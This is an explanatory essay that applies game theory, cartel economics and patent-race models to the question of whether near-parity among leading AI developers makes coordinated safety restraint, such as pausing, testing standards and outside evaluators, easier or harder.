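# Whether parity among AI developers makes coordination on safety easier or harder

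## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the world's most capable AI models and compete for customers, researchers and investment. Each must decide how long to spend making a model safe before releasing it or training the next one, and rivals can use that time to catch up or pull ahead. In the second half of 2026, the heads of several of these companies called for the whole field to slow down. Whether competitors can slow down together may depend on how evenly matched they are.

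Parity here means that the leading developers' best models are so close in ability that any of them could soon be first. The capability gap, or lead, is how far the leader is ahead of a rival (a laggard), measured in benchmark points or months of progress. The leading developers are close in late 2026. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the best released models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tie on its index of many benchmarks. Both companies have stronger models that they have not released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

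### Two opposite predictions

Some people expect parity to make agreement on safety easier. Developers with equally good models stand to gain similar amounts from the next model and lose similar amounts in a disaster, so a rule that suits one should roughly suit the other. Neither has a lead to give up, and if both slow down by the same amount, they stay level. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, counts this preservation of relative positions among the benefits of universal restraint. Equals can also punish each other for breaking an agreement, because a rival just behind the cheater can go back to full speed and soon erase its gains. A developer that is years ahead doesn't face this threat and has little reason to sign an agreement.

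*The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), formalizes this reasoning. In its model, two states compete to develop a technology, and the leader can share some discoveries with the laggard in return for restraint. When being first matters a great deal and smaller advances along the way also bring large benefits, the two states avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to bargain. But Stafford and Trager also found that the gap can be too small for a bargain, which counts against the view that perfect equality is ideal.

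The contrary prediction is that developers race hardest when they are evenly matched. When two models are nearly tied, a small improvement decides which is better, so an extra month of work is worth more to a developer in a tie than to one that is far ahead or far behind. If the first to arrive takes most of the customers, or in the extreme case gains a decisive military advantage, delay is too risky for any developer in a tie. Each knows that its rival is reasoning the same way, and expects the rival to exploit any pause. Safety testing is then an obvious thing to shorten. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are closely matched.

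A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, describes this reasoning in the reaction to r1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The United States had seemed comfortably ahead, but r1 suggested that a Chinese developer could match the best American models. Advocates of racing concluded that the United States had to race harder.

### Holding back alone and holding back together

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing unilateral restraint with coordination. Unilateral restraint means slowing down, testing longer or withholding a model without any promise from rivals to do the same. Coordination means that each developer keeps to its restraint because the others do, whether under a signed agreement or a tacit understanding.

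Anthropic restrained itself unilaterally in 2026 when it delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also distinguishes unilateral from coordinated restraint. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out a plan that begins with a step Anthropic takes by itself, admitting outside evaluators, and then moves to steps that need the rest of the industry and later other governments. The plan's goal is pacing, which means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up, not stopping.

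Parity may well discourage a developer from holding back alone while helping several hold back together. Two simple games help explain how this could happen.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose to race or to hold back without knowing the other's choice. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters for now. A set of choices is an equilibrium if neither developer would gain by changing only its own choice.

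The prisoner's dilemma looks like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to race and get 1 each, even though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back.

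In the trust game (also called the stag hunt) one comparison changes:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still wants to race if B races, but now prefers to hold back if B holds back. There are two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which neither does, and the difficulty is being confident about what the other will do. The numbers come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), which argues that a race between the United States and China toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, has this form. (The paper's printed table has the 0s and 2s the other way round, which does not fit its text.) Katzke and Futerman think A could solve the problem by credibly committing to hold back if B does. In the trust game, A would want to keep that promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would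 rather break it, so something else would have to hold A to it, such as a penalty, an inspector, or the prospect of future dealings.

Commentators usually describe competition among AI developers as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both tables equally well. To tell which table applies, we would need to know whether a developer wants to race against a rival who is already holding back, and there is little reporting on this. Martin (2026), in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also wrote of "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", but the companies he describes want assurance that a rival would not take advantage of their slowing down. If assurance would be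 enough for them, they are in a trust game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say that the case for racing relies on the prisoner's dilemma, and they reject that model because they think racing is worse for the racer than its advocates suppose.

### What parity does in one model

The answer depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with the prize, and the size of the lead moves the dividing line. The model of Roussel and colleagues makes this exact. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing loses control of its system with probability 0.15, and the disaster costs both states C, where a safe win is worth 1. Write s = 0.85 for the safety level of a racer, W for the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes all), σ for technological uncertainty, B = (1 − s)/σ for the boost that racing gives against a pausing rival, and q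 for the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state then pauses

- in answer to a pause, if C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] · (1 − e^−B) · q − 1;
- in answer to racing, if C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] · (e^B − 1) · q − 1.

At parity q is one half for both. With σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2 on the model's scale, the leader would win an even contest 88% of the time, so q is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the laggard. Setting W = 1 gives these thresholds:

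| How costly must a disaster be? | At parity | At a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| For the leader to pause while the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 |
| For a pause by both to be an equilibrium | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Parity makes it harder for a state to pause alone but easier for states to pause together. A state with a comfortable lead can pause alone and still probably win, while a tied state will do so only if it fears disaster far more than it values winning. A state that is behind is reluctant to join a mutual pause, because pausing together almost guarantees that it loses. At parity neither state is behind, so this obstacle disappears.

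This supports the view that equals will agree, but only to a limited extent. At parity, when C is between 1.6 and 8.9, a race by both states is also an equilibrium, so they are in a trust game and could end up both pausing or both racing. When the gap is 0.2 and C is just above 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard does best to pause too, so no trust is necessary. In this model, then, parity widens the range in which a mutual pause can last but does less to bring one about. The model is also limited to two players who choose once.

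### Why repetition matters

AI developers choose between racing and restraint with each new model, so a developer that races on one model has to deal with its rival's response on the next. The prospect of that response can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose two developers repeatedly face the payoffs of 3, 4, 1 and 0 from the first table, and each holds back as long as the other has always held back, but races forever after any breach. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the developer is impatient or doubts that there will be a next round. Holding back forever is worth 3/(1 − d). Breaking the agreement is worth 4 now and 1 in every later round, or 4 + d/(1 − d) in total. Holding back is at least as good whenever d is one third or more.

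Small changes to the example show why the two predictions differ. Suppose A is so far ahead that it would do well even in an open race, and gets 2.5 from one instead of 1. A then has less to fear from a race, so d has to be at least two thirds instead of one third. This is the argument that parity helps. Now suppose A is tied again, and the reward for a breach is 5 instead of 4 because getting one step ahead is especially valuable in a tie. The minimum d rises from one third to one half, which is the argument that parity hurts. Parity plausibly makes punishment more painful and cheating more tempting, and the logic of repeated play doesn't determine which effect is larger.

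How long it takes to detect a breach also matters. If B needs an extra round to discover A's breach, A collects the 4 twice, and d must be at least 0.58. This delay, called the monitoring lag, is a practical worry because developers can train models internally long before outsiders see them.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied the same threat in a model where two firms choose their speed continuously. When the firms start level and risk is low enough for permanent racing to be a believable punishment, they can pace together indefinitely if and only if each prefers joint pacing to joint racing. In some range of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and neither firm can reach the better outcome just by slowing down on its own.

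All of this fails if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in the final round, so both companies race in it. Since they will race then whatever happens earlier, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Anyone who believes that the first company to build superintelligence wins everything believes in something like a last round. *The Tragedy of Productivity* acknowledges that this belief may be mistaken, for instance if several developers build superintelligence within a short time of each other.

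### What parity does not mean

Parity is distinct from the number of rivals. Two developers can be evenly matched, and so can seven, but each of the seven has more partners to satisfy and monitor. Roussel and colleagues expect additional developers to narrow the range of conditions in which a pause is rational.

Parity also doesn't imply that rivals often overtake each other. One developer might stay a few weeks ahead for years. In another field, the lead might change with every release, with each new leader briefly far ahead. Frequent changes of leader could make a firm more willing to accept a rule that binds whoever is leading, since it expects to be both ahead and behind before long.

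Developers with equally capable models can also differ in how much a pause of the same length would harm them. A firm with large profits from other products can survive a three-month delay that would ruin a firm dependent on borrowed money, and a firm with more chips can make up lost time faster.

Finally, even when the leaders are level with one another, outsiders may be close behind. Outsiders are developers that have not joined an agreement and may catch up while its members hold back. In July 2026, Axios reported that American companies and officials had a similar fear about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An agreement is easiest when the leaders are close together and everyone else is far behind. If outsiders are close too, the leaders may not dare to slow down even if they trust each other completely.

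### What developers could agree on

"Coordination on safety" covers measures that require very different sacrifices from firms, and the same game may not describe them all. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios built on game theory, matches standard-setting to games in which the parties mainly need to pick the same option, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and capability races to the prisoner's dilemma. The measures below are ordered roughly from least to most damaging to a firm's competitive position.

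1. **Testing standards.** Developers agree on how to test for dangerous behavior, and perhaps attack each other's models to find weaknesses. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, carried an article proposing both. Everyone can go on building at the same speed.
2. **Shared incident reports.** Developers tell each other about accidents and near misses. This costs some embarrassment and may give away technical secrets.
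3. **Outside evaluators.** Independent staff work inside the company with access like an employee's. They slow little down by themselves, but they expose internal work and can catch a firm that breaks its other promises.
4. **Release delays.** A developer keeps a finished model off the market until it has passed certain tests. It loses sales, and possibly customers for good, though it can still use the model internally.
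5. **Limits on the speed of development.** One proposal from Amodei is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to build its successor. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to VandeHei and Allen, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each one. Such rules restrain the thing the companies compete over, and a firm that obeys them while a rival secretly does not could lose its place at the front.

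## Cartel theory: why equal firms find it easier to keep an agreement

Cartels are the best-studied example of rivals holding back together. Firms that sell the same product all earn more when prices are high, but any one of them can earn even more for a while by slightly undercutting the rest. Price-fixing agreements are illegal in the United States and the European Union, so no court will enforce them and the members must do it themselves. Sometimes firms keep prices high without even speaking to each other, because each expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Economists call this tacit collusion.

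*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a survey for the European Commission, gives two conditions for retaliation to work. The firm that cheated must lose more from the retaliation than it gained by cheating, and the other firms must want to retaliate once the breach has happened. The simplest threat, a return to ordinary competition, easily meets the second condition because each firm would choose to compete anyway once it had stopped trusting the others.

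### How patient the firms must be

Suppose two firms make the same product at the same cost, and at the agreed price they earn 1 between them in each period. A firm with a share s of the market earns s. If it shaves its price, it takes the whole market and earns 1, but only for one period. The other firm then cuts its price to cost, and neither makes a profit again. As before, d is the weight a firm puts on the next period, which economists call the discount factor. Keeping the agreement forever is worth s + ds + d²s + …, which adds up to s/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 1. The firm therefore stays in if

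s/(1 − d) ≥ 1, or d ≥ 1 − s.

With equal shares, each of two firms needs a discount factor of at least 0.5. In a 70/30 split, the larger firm needs only 0.3, but the smaller one needs 0.7 because it has more customers to steal and less to lose afterwards. The agreement fails as soon as either firm wants to leave, so it depends on the higher of the two minimums, which is lowest when the shares are equal. With n equal firms, each needs a discount factor of at least 1 − 1/n.

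Slow detection raises all these numbers. A firm that cheats and has the market to itself for T periods earns 1 + d + … + d^(T−1), which equals (1 − d^T)/(1 − d), so the condition becomes d^T ≥ 1 − s. For two equal firms and a two-period delay, d must be at least the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

| Minimum discount factor | Rivals respond after one period | Rivals respond after two periods |
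|---|---|---|
| Each of two equal firms | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| The smaller firm in a 70/30 split | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Each of three equal firms | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Each of five equal firms | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Each of seven equal firms | 0.86 | 0.93 |

In this model, adding a third equal firm does almost as much damage as moving from an even split to 70/30.

The thresholds look easy to meet if d reflects only interest rates. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per period, and no firm that can change its prices every week faces a weekly rate near that. Doubt about the future is more likely to lower d. If the market has a 40% chance of disappearing in each period, d can't be higher than 0.6, however patient the managers are.

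Ivaldi and colleagues warn against reading too much into market shares. Two firms with identical products and costs have no obvious reason to split the market 70/30. When shares are unequal, the firms usually differ in something more basic, such as cost, capacity or quality.

### Firms with unequal abilities

When firms differ in ability, the stronger one may be harder to keep in the agreement. For example, two firms with unit costs of 4 and 5 might equally split a market of one sale per period at a price of 10, the most customers will pay. The low-cost firm then earns 3 per period, half of the 6 it would earn from the whole market. If it cheats, it earns 6 for one period. In the price war that follows, it still earns about 1 per period by selling at just under 5, while its rival earns nothing. The low-cost firm therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.6 to keep the agreement, while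 its rival needs only 0.5.

The firms can try to fix this by giving the low-cost firm more customers, but each customer it receives makes the other firm more tempted to cheat. The best split, about 55/45, lowers the requirement to 0.55, which is still higher than for two equally efficient firms. If the rival's cost were above 7, the low-cost firm would earn more from an open price war than from half the market, so it would refuse an equal split.

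Having a better product is the closest thing in cartel theory to a capability lead between AI models, and it has the same effect as having lower costs. The firm with the better product makes more on each customer it takes from its rival and has less to fear from a price war. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion gets harder as that firm's quality advantage grows.

Unequal capacity also makes an agreement harder to keep, at least when capacity is scarce. In *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003) studied firms that can each serve only a limited number of customers. If 100 customers will each pay up to 1 and two firms can serve 60 each, the required discount factor is 0.5. If one firm can instead serve 80 and the other 40, and they divide the customers in the same proportion, the large firm normally sells to about 67. If it cheats, it sells to 80.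 In the price war that follows, its rival can take at most 40 customers, so the large firm can still charge the other 60 the full price. The large firm therefore loses little by cheating, and the required discount factor rises to 0.67.

When the firms together have far more capacity than the market needs, the result can reverse. With the same 100 customers and three firms that can each serve all of them, the requirement is 0.67. If two of the firms can serve only 50 each and the third can serve 200, it drops to 0.5. The two small firms together can still punish the large one fully, but each gains less from cheating, and the large firm has no use for capacity beyond 100 customers. By analogy, inequality in computing power should harm an agreement among AI developers more when computing power is scarce.

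Vasconcelos (2005), in *Tacit Collusion, Cost Asymmetries, and Mergers*, modelled firms that choose how much to produce and that each own part of an asset affecting their costs. He reached the more usual conclusion that a merger makes collusion harder if it makes ownership more unequal. Garrod and Olczak (2014), in *Collusion under Private Monitoring with Asymmetric Capacity Constraints*, found much the same for firms that can see only their own prices and sales. Collusion becomes harder if the largest firm has more capacity or the smallest has less. In later work, Garrod and Olczak wrote of a "clear consensus" in recent theory that asymmetry hinders collusion.

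Competition authorities worry that firms of similar size will coordinate. When Nestlé bid for the bottled-water company Perrier in 1992, it planned to sell Volvic, one of Perrier's main brands, to a third producer, BSN. That would have left two large firms of about the same size. As Compte and colleagues recount, the European Commission thought such similar firms would easily coordinate their prices. It approved the deal only after Nestlé promised to sell several other brands and three billion litres of capacity to a new competitor. The Commission also noted that the technology was mature and that research played no major role, which is hardly true of AI.

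### What ends real cartels

The historical record suggests that entry by outsiders and bargaining problems each end more cartels than cheating does, and that the discount factor therefore doesn't explain most of what happens to cartels. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed dozens of empirical studies and found that cartels last about five years on average, though many collapse within a year and some survive for decades. The review also includes detailed histories of 19 industries, which together had 50 cartel episodes. Entry by outsiders ended just over a third of these episodes, bargaining problems about a quarter, and cheating fewer than a tenth.

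These numbers may not represent all cartels, because historians tend to choose cartels that left good records and prosecution data cover only those that were caught. Internal conflict also plays a bigger role in larger statistical samples. It ended as many as 59% of the cartels in one of them, but that figure includes both secret cheating and open disagreement.

Equality probably helps firms most with bargaining. Equal firms have an obvious way to divide the market, whereas firms with different costs want different prices and can each argue for a different split. Two older studies in the review found that cartels raised prices more successfully when the members had similar costs, and when they were few and similar in size.

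Cheating does so little damage partly because successful cartels work hard to detect it. Without good information, a firm that loses sales can't tell whether a rival undercut it or demand fell. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which the firms have to start a price war in either case, because otherwise any firm that cheated would blame weak demand. If demand vanishes in one period out of five, two equal firms need a discount factor of at least 0.625 to keep the agreement, and if it vanishes more than half the time, no amount of patience is enough. AI developers could face a similar problem when a rival's model suddenly improves, because the rival might have broken the agreement or made an honest discovery.

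Many real cartels avoided the problem by selling through a joint agency or by sending their figures to a third party. European cardboard producers reported their orders, output and sales to a Swiss company called Fides, which sent back totals. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, a firm that sold more than its quota had to buy from a firm that had sold less. Such arrangements seem to work better than threats. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein, 2011) found that cartels with a compensation scheme were much less likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to. The second finding suggests that threats work best when they don't have to be carried out, but it doesn't prove that punishment does harm, because retaliation may be partly a symptom of a cartel that is already failing.

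Unequal firms can also cope with their differences by meeting, negotiating and compensating each other. The economist Stephen Davies compared mergers in which the European Commission feared tacit collusion with cartels that authorities had prosecuted. The feared collusion was nearly always between two fairly equal firms, while the prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very different sizes. Davies cautions that this evidence is indirect, but it fits the idea that equality matters most to firms that can't talk. The case for parity is therefore stronger for a tacit understanding between AI developers than for a signed agreement with inspectors.

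### When a dominant firm helps

When an agreement needs someone to pay for it, equals may each wait for the other to do so. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group is more likely to obtain something that benefits all its members if one of them gains enough to provide it alone. Suppose a price agreement earns two firms 10 a year in total, but one of them has to spend 6 a year on monitoring. Equal firms gain 5 each, so neither will pay. In a 70/30 split, the larger firm gains 7, so it will pay. But the smaller firm then needs a discount factor of at least 0.7 to keep to the agreement, and in a 90/10 split it would need at least 0.9, so too much inequality leads the smaller firm to break the agreement.

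In *Asymmetric Collusion and Merger Policy*, Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos (2007) proved that, for some levels of the cost that falls on the largest firm, moderately unequal firms collude while equal and very unequal firms do not. This holds if the cartel divides its gains so that the largest firm's gain grows with its advantage, as when the firms maximize their joint profit. If the firms freeze their market shares at the old level, even slight inequality makes collusion harder.

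In the 1990s, for example, the engineering company ABB led a European cartel in heating pipes. When a smaller firm called Powerpipe stayed outside the cartel and tried to expand, ABB set out to bankrupt it, partly by hiring away its managing director and other key staff at unusually high salaries. Ganslandt, Persson and Vasconcelos observe in *Asymmetric Cartels* that many convicted cartels had a leader much larger than its rivals.

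A large firm can also sustain an agreement by cutting its own output when demand is weak so that less efficient members can survive. Levenstein and Suslow cite work on producers that do this, as Saudi Arabia has done in the oil exporters' group OPEC. But they add that although a dominant firm can punish the other members, they may be too small to punish it.

How far this applies to AI depends on whether developers can share the burden of a safety measure. Developers of similar size have an obvious way to split the budget of a joint testing body. But the first developer to delay a release takes the whole loss from the delay, which is easier to bear with a comfortable lead, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues.

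### Outsiders, mavericks and breakthroughs

Equality among the members does not stop outsiders from entering. Suppose that in each period there is a probability m that an outsider enters and competes away that period's profits. Cheating in a period without entry is as profitable as before, but the agreement now yields profits in only a fraction 1 − m of future periods. Two equal firms then need a discount factor of at least 1/(2 − m) to sustain the agreement. When m is one half, that is 0.67, the same as for three equal firms with no outsiders. By this measure, admitting an outsider as an equal third member helps only if it would otherwise enter in more than half of all periods.

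A cartel's high prices attract new competitors. American salt producers repeatedly tried to fix prices in the 19th century, but according to Levenstein and Suslow, each attempt collapsed within a year or two because new producers could enter so easily. AI developers who slow down would create a different opening, since outsiders could catch up by continuing at their usual speed.

A member with unusual interests, which economists call a maverick, can do similar damage. Suppose two of three firms have a discount factor of 0.8, so each will keep to the agreement for as little as 20% of the market. They can offer the third firm up to 60%, which is enough to keep it in the agreement if its discount factor is at least 0.4. If the first two are less patient, at 0.7, they need 30% each and can offer only 40%, so the third firm's discount factor has to be at least 0.6. A developer about to run out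 of money might be too impatient to accept any share its rivals could offer, even if its models are as good as theirs.

Rapid innovation weakens an agreement for a related reason. Let r be the probability in each period that one of two equal firms makes a breakthrough that drives the other out of business. An honest firm and a cheat have the same chance of making the breakthrough, so its value does not affect whether a firm does better by cheating. But the agreement and the threat that protects it survive each period only with probability 1 − r. The condition for an equal pair becomes d(1 − r) ≥ 0.5. If r is 0.4, the discount factor d has to be at least 0.83, and if r is 0.5 or more, no agreement can last.

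That result is about price agreements in an innovative industry. Ivaldi and colleagues are even more pessimistic about agreements on research itself, which they consider "very unlikely". Firms can't easily see each other's research, and its results are uncertain and slow to appear. This is a serious objection to pacing, which is an agreement about research. But Ivaldi and colleagues had in mind firms with no inspectors. Outside evaluators working inside each company could make research much more visible, although they couldn't make it more predictable.

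### Agreeing on one thing and competing on another

Firms that agree on price usually still compete in other ways. Economists call this partial collusion, or semicollusion. *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal, 1994) studies firms that collude only on price and compete in areas such as capacity or research. The price agreement makes each customer more profitable, so the firms spend more on winning customers. This extra spending can exceed the extra profit, leaving the firms worse off than if they had never agreed.

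Suppose two equal firms divide a market worth V in proportion to what each spends on advertising. Each does best by spending V/4. If a price agreement raises V from 20 to 100, each firm's advertising bill rises from 5 to 25, and the added advertising uses up half of the gain. The firms would waste even more if a small advantage in advertising won more of the market. Real cartels have repeatedly had to deal with this kind of competition. Levenstein and Suslow report that American sugar refiners met every week to adjust their agreement, partly because members kept finding new dimensions on which to cheat.

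Suppose the leading AI developers agree on a set of safety tests but not on features or release dates. Each still wants to release the next model first. It can use more chips to make up for time spent on testing, start the tests before the model is finished, or drop precautions that the tests don't measure. Parity probably strengthens these temptations, since a small improvement matters most when developers are level. And if every model passes the same tests, a developer may find it harder to win customers by being safer than the agreement requires.

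If the tests catch the dangerous behavior, developers who agree on testing can still compete on price and convenience without doing much harm. If the danger comes from capabilities advancing too fast, a testing agreement doesn't address the main problem, and could make it worse by reassuring customers, which would raise the reward for being first. An agreement that also limited the speed of development would avoid this, but it would have to cover research, where breaches are hardest to see.

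### Where the analogy fails

A firm that discovers a rival's price cut can match it the following week, so the rival keeps only the money it has already made. An AI developer that breaks a pacing agreement gets a better model, and still has it after its rivals find out. In the condition d^T ≥ 1 − s, T covers the whole time the cheat is alone in the market, whether its rivals haven't noticed the breach or can't yet catch up. If a breach puts one of two equals ahead for six periods, each needs a discount factor of at least 0.89 to keep the agreement. The minimum rises to 0.94 for twelve periods, and no discount factor is high enough if the lead is permanent.

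Factories raise the same difficulty. If a firm secretly builds a large plant, its rivals face what Ivaldi and colleagues call a "fait accompli" and may have no choice but to adapt. In a study of the paper industry cited in the survey, the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn found no scope for collusion over capacity if demand is constant and plants never wear out. If demand grows or plants wear out quickly, firms have to keep building, and a cheat can lose out in the next round of construction. AI models become outdated quickly, which should help sustain an agreement in the same way. It would help less if a better model also speeds up work on its successor, or if customers who switch to the leader tend to stay. Parity also helps, because evenly matched rivals have less catching up to do after a breach.

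Retaliation is also more dangerous among AI developers than in a price cartel. A price war costs the firms money but benefits their customers, whereas a race to develop AI endangers everyone, including the developers. A developer that wants an agreement because it fears this danger may therefore be unwilling to carry out the threat to race that supports the agreement. But the same fear can make the threat unnecessary. A firm that cheats on a price cartel always gains in the short run, while a developer that cuts corners on safety may suffer from the resulting disaster too. If the risk of disaster outweighs the gain from cheating, the developers are in a trust game.

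The last difference is who benefits. Cartel members keep all the money they make at their customers' expense. Much of the benefit of safer AI goes to people outside the agreement, and a developer that thinks only of its own profit will ignore that benefit when deciding whether to comply. Customers have often tried to break cartels. Rayon buyers spread rumors of cheating to provoke it, and potash buyers tried to produce their own. But customers and governments that want safe AI have a reason to support a safety agreement, and could do so by reporting breaches and refusing to buy from developers that commit them. A price cartel also has to stay hidden, whereas developers can publish a safety agreement and invite inspectors, as far as competition law allows.

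## Theories of innovation races: why level rivals run hardest

Cartel theory is mainly about firms selling a product they already have. AI developers are also competing to build the next one, and economists have other models for such races. In most of these models, rivals spend the most on research when they are level.

### A contest for one prize

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth V. Their abilities are a and b, and they spend x and y on research. The first firm wins with probability ax/(ax + by), so each firm's chance is proportional to its ability times its spending. Neither firm gets its spending back. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock.

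The first firm's expected profit is V·ax/(ax + by) − x. It adds effort until one more unit of spending raises its expected winnings by one unit, which happens when V·ab·y/(ax + by)² = 1. For the second firm, the condition is V·ab·x/(ax + by)² = 1. Both can hold only if x = y, so the firms spend the same amount even when their abilities differ:

x = y = V·ab/(a + b)²

If p is either firm's resulting chance of winning, this equals V·p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. Extra effort is worth most when the result is in doubt. With V = 100, the formula gives these results:

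| Ratio of abilities | Each firm spends | Stronger firm's chance | Stronger firm's expected profit | Weaker firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 | 25 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.75 | 75% | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 9 to 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 | 1 |

A firm that holds back alone also loses a larger share of its expected profit if it is level with its rival than if it is well ahead. If one of two equal firms halves its effort while the other still spends 25, its chance of winning falls to a third and it loses a sixth of its expected profit. A firm three times as able as its rival would lose a tenth by halving its effort, and one nine times as able would lose less than a twentieth.

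These results depend on the formula. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) compared the standard models in which rivals choose their effort once, and found no general rule that inequality reduces effort. They call the contest above a "knife-edge case" because both firms' efforts are always equal and both peak at parity. In other models, the stronger firm works harder as the weaker one reduces its effort, or total effort rises with inequality.

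The source of the inequality also matters. If two equally able firms compete for a prize worth 300 to one and 100 to the other, the first spends 56.25 and the second 18.75. Their total is 75, compared with 50 if the prize were worth 100 to both. A lead can therefore intensify the race if it makes the leader value the prize more. The evidence is mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin cite studies in which a star competitor made rivals perform worse in golf and chess but better in sprinting and swimming. Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues (2021) found the most effort in laboratory contests when abilities were unequal.

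### How a small lead can end a race

In models of patent races, as in real races, firms can see who is ahead and change their effort along the way. The first firm to make a discovery gets the patent, and the loser usually gets nothing.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two firms that work at the same fixed speed. The longer a firm has worked, the more likely it is to make the discovery at any moment. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research, but both firms would expect to lose money if they both carried on to the end. In this model, a firm that starts even slightly later than its rival gives up immediately.

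To see why, suppose both firms stay in the race. The early firm will be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile whatever its rival does. The late firm would still expect a loss at that point, so it would quit. Both firms can foresee this, so the late firm never starts, even if its chance of making the discovery first would be almost as good as the early firm's.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race without luck, in which two firms take turns advancing. They found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. But the winner need not be the firm nearest the finish. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, explains that a firm that values the prize more, is more patient or can advance at lower cost can be behind and still make its rival give up. A developer slightly behind on benchmarks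 but with far more chips might be the true leader in this sense.

Such results are less likely to apply when second place is worth having. An AI developer that comes second can still sell its models, which gives it a reason to continue.

### Why laggards keep racing

Laggards also stay in the race if they can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen, one of which is luck. If research has two stages, a firm with less experience may still finish the first stage before its rival and become the favorite.

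The other is secrecy. In their third model, each firm advances by zero, one or two steps per period, and sees its rival's progress one period late. Two steps in a period cost more than twice as much as one. A firm that is two or more steps behind gives up, and the leader then moves one step at a time. Level firms both go fast, at least once the finish is near enough. A firm one step behind sometimes gives up but sometimes tries to catch up, so the leader can't safely slow down. Suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 5 and two steps cost 12. If the leader has one step left and the laggard has two, the leader goes fast 76% of the time and the laggard gives up 86% of the time.

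When firms can see each other's progress sooner, a smaller lead is enough to make the firm behind give up. An AI developer that seems to be behind can hope to catch up unnoticed, because its rivals can't see its unreleased models. Besides policing an agreement, inspectors who made progress visible would reduce that hope.

Vickers also studied races in which firms choose how hard to work and luck determines when they finish each stage. Working at rate x costs x²/2 per unit of time and gives a probability x per unit of time of finishing the current stage. He calculated these rates for a prize worth 1:

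| Stages left for leader and laggard | Leader's rate | Laggard's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.359 | 0.359 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.308 | 0.190 |
| 3 and 3 | 0.299 | 0.299 |

When a laggard draws level at the last stage, its rate of effort more than doubles and the leader's rises by three quarters. Level firms work hard because their expected gains depend heavily on who finishes the next stage first. If the prize is worth 100 and each firm has two stages left, each expects to gain about 26 after costs. Whichever finishes the next stage first then expects 62, and the other only 8.

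But effort also depends on how close the firms are to the finish. Two level firms with three stages left work less hard than a leader with one stage left and a rival with two. By this reasoning, parity between AI developers is most dangerous when they believe the decisive breakthrough is near.

Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, confirmed the main pattern. In their principal model, the leader works harder than the laggard, and effort rises as the gap closes. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty*, tested the theory in a laboratory and mostly failed to find the predicted effect of the gap.

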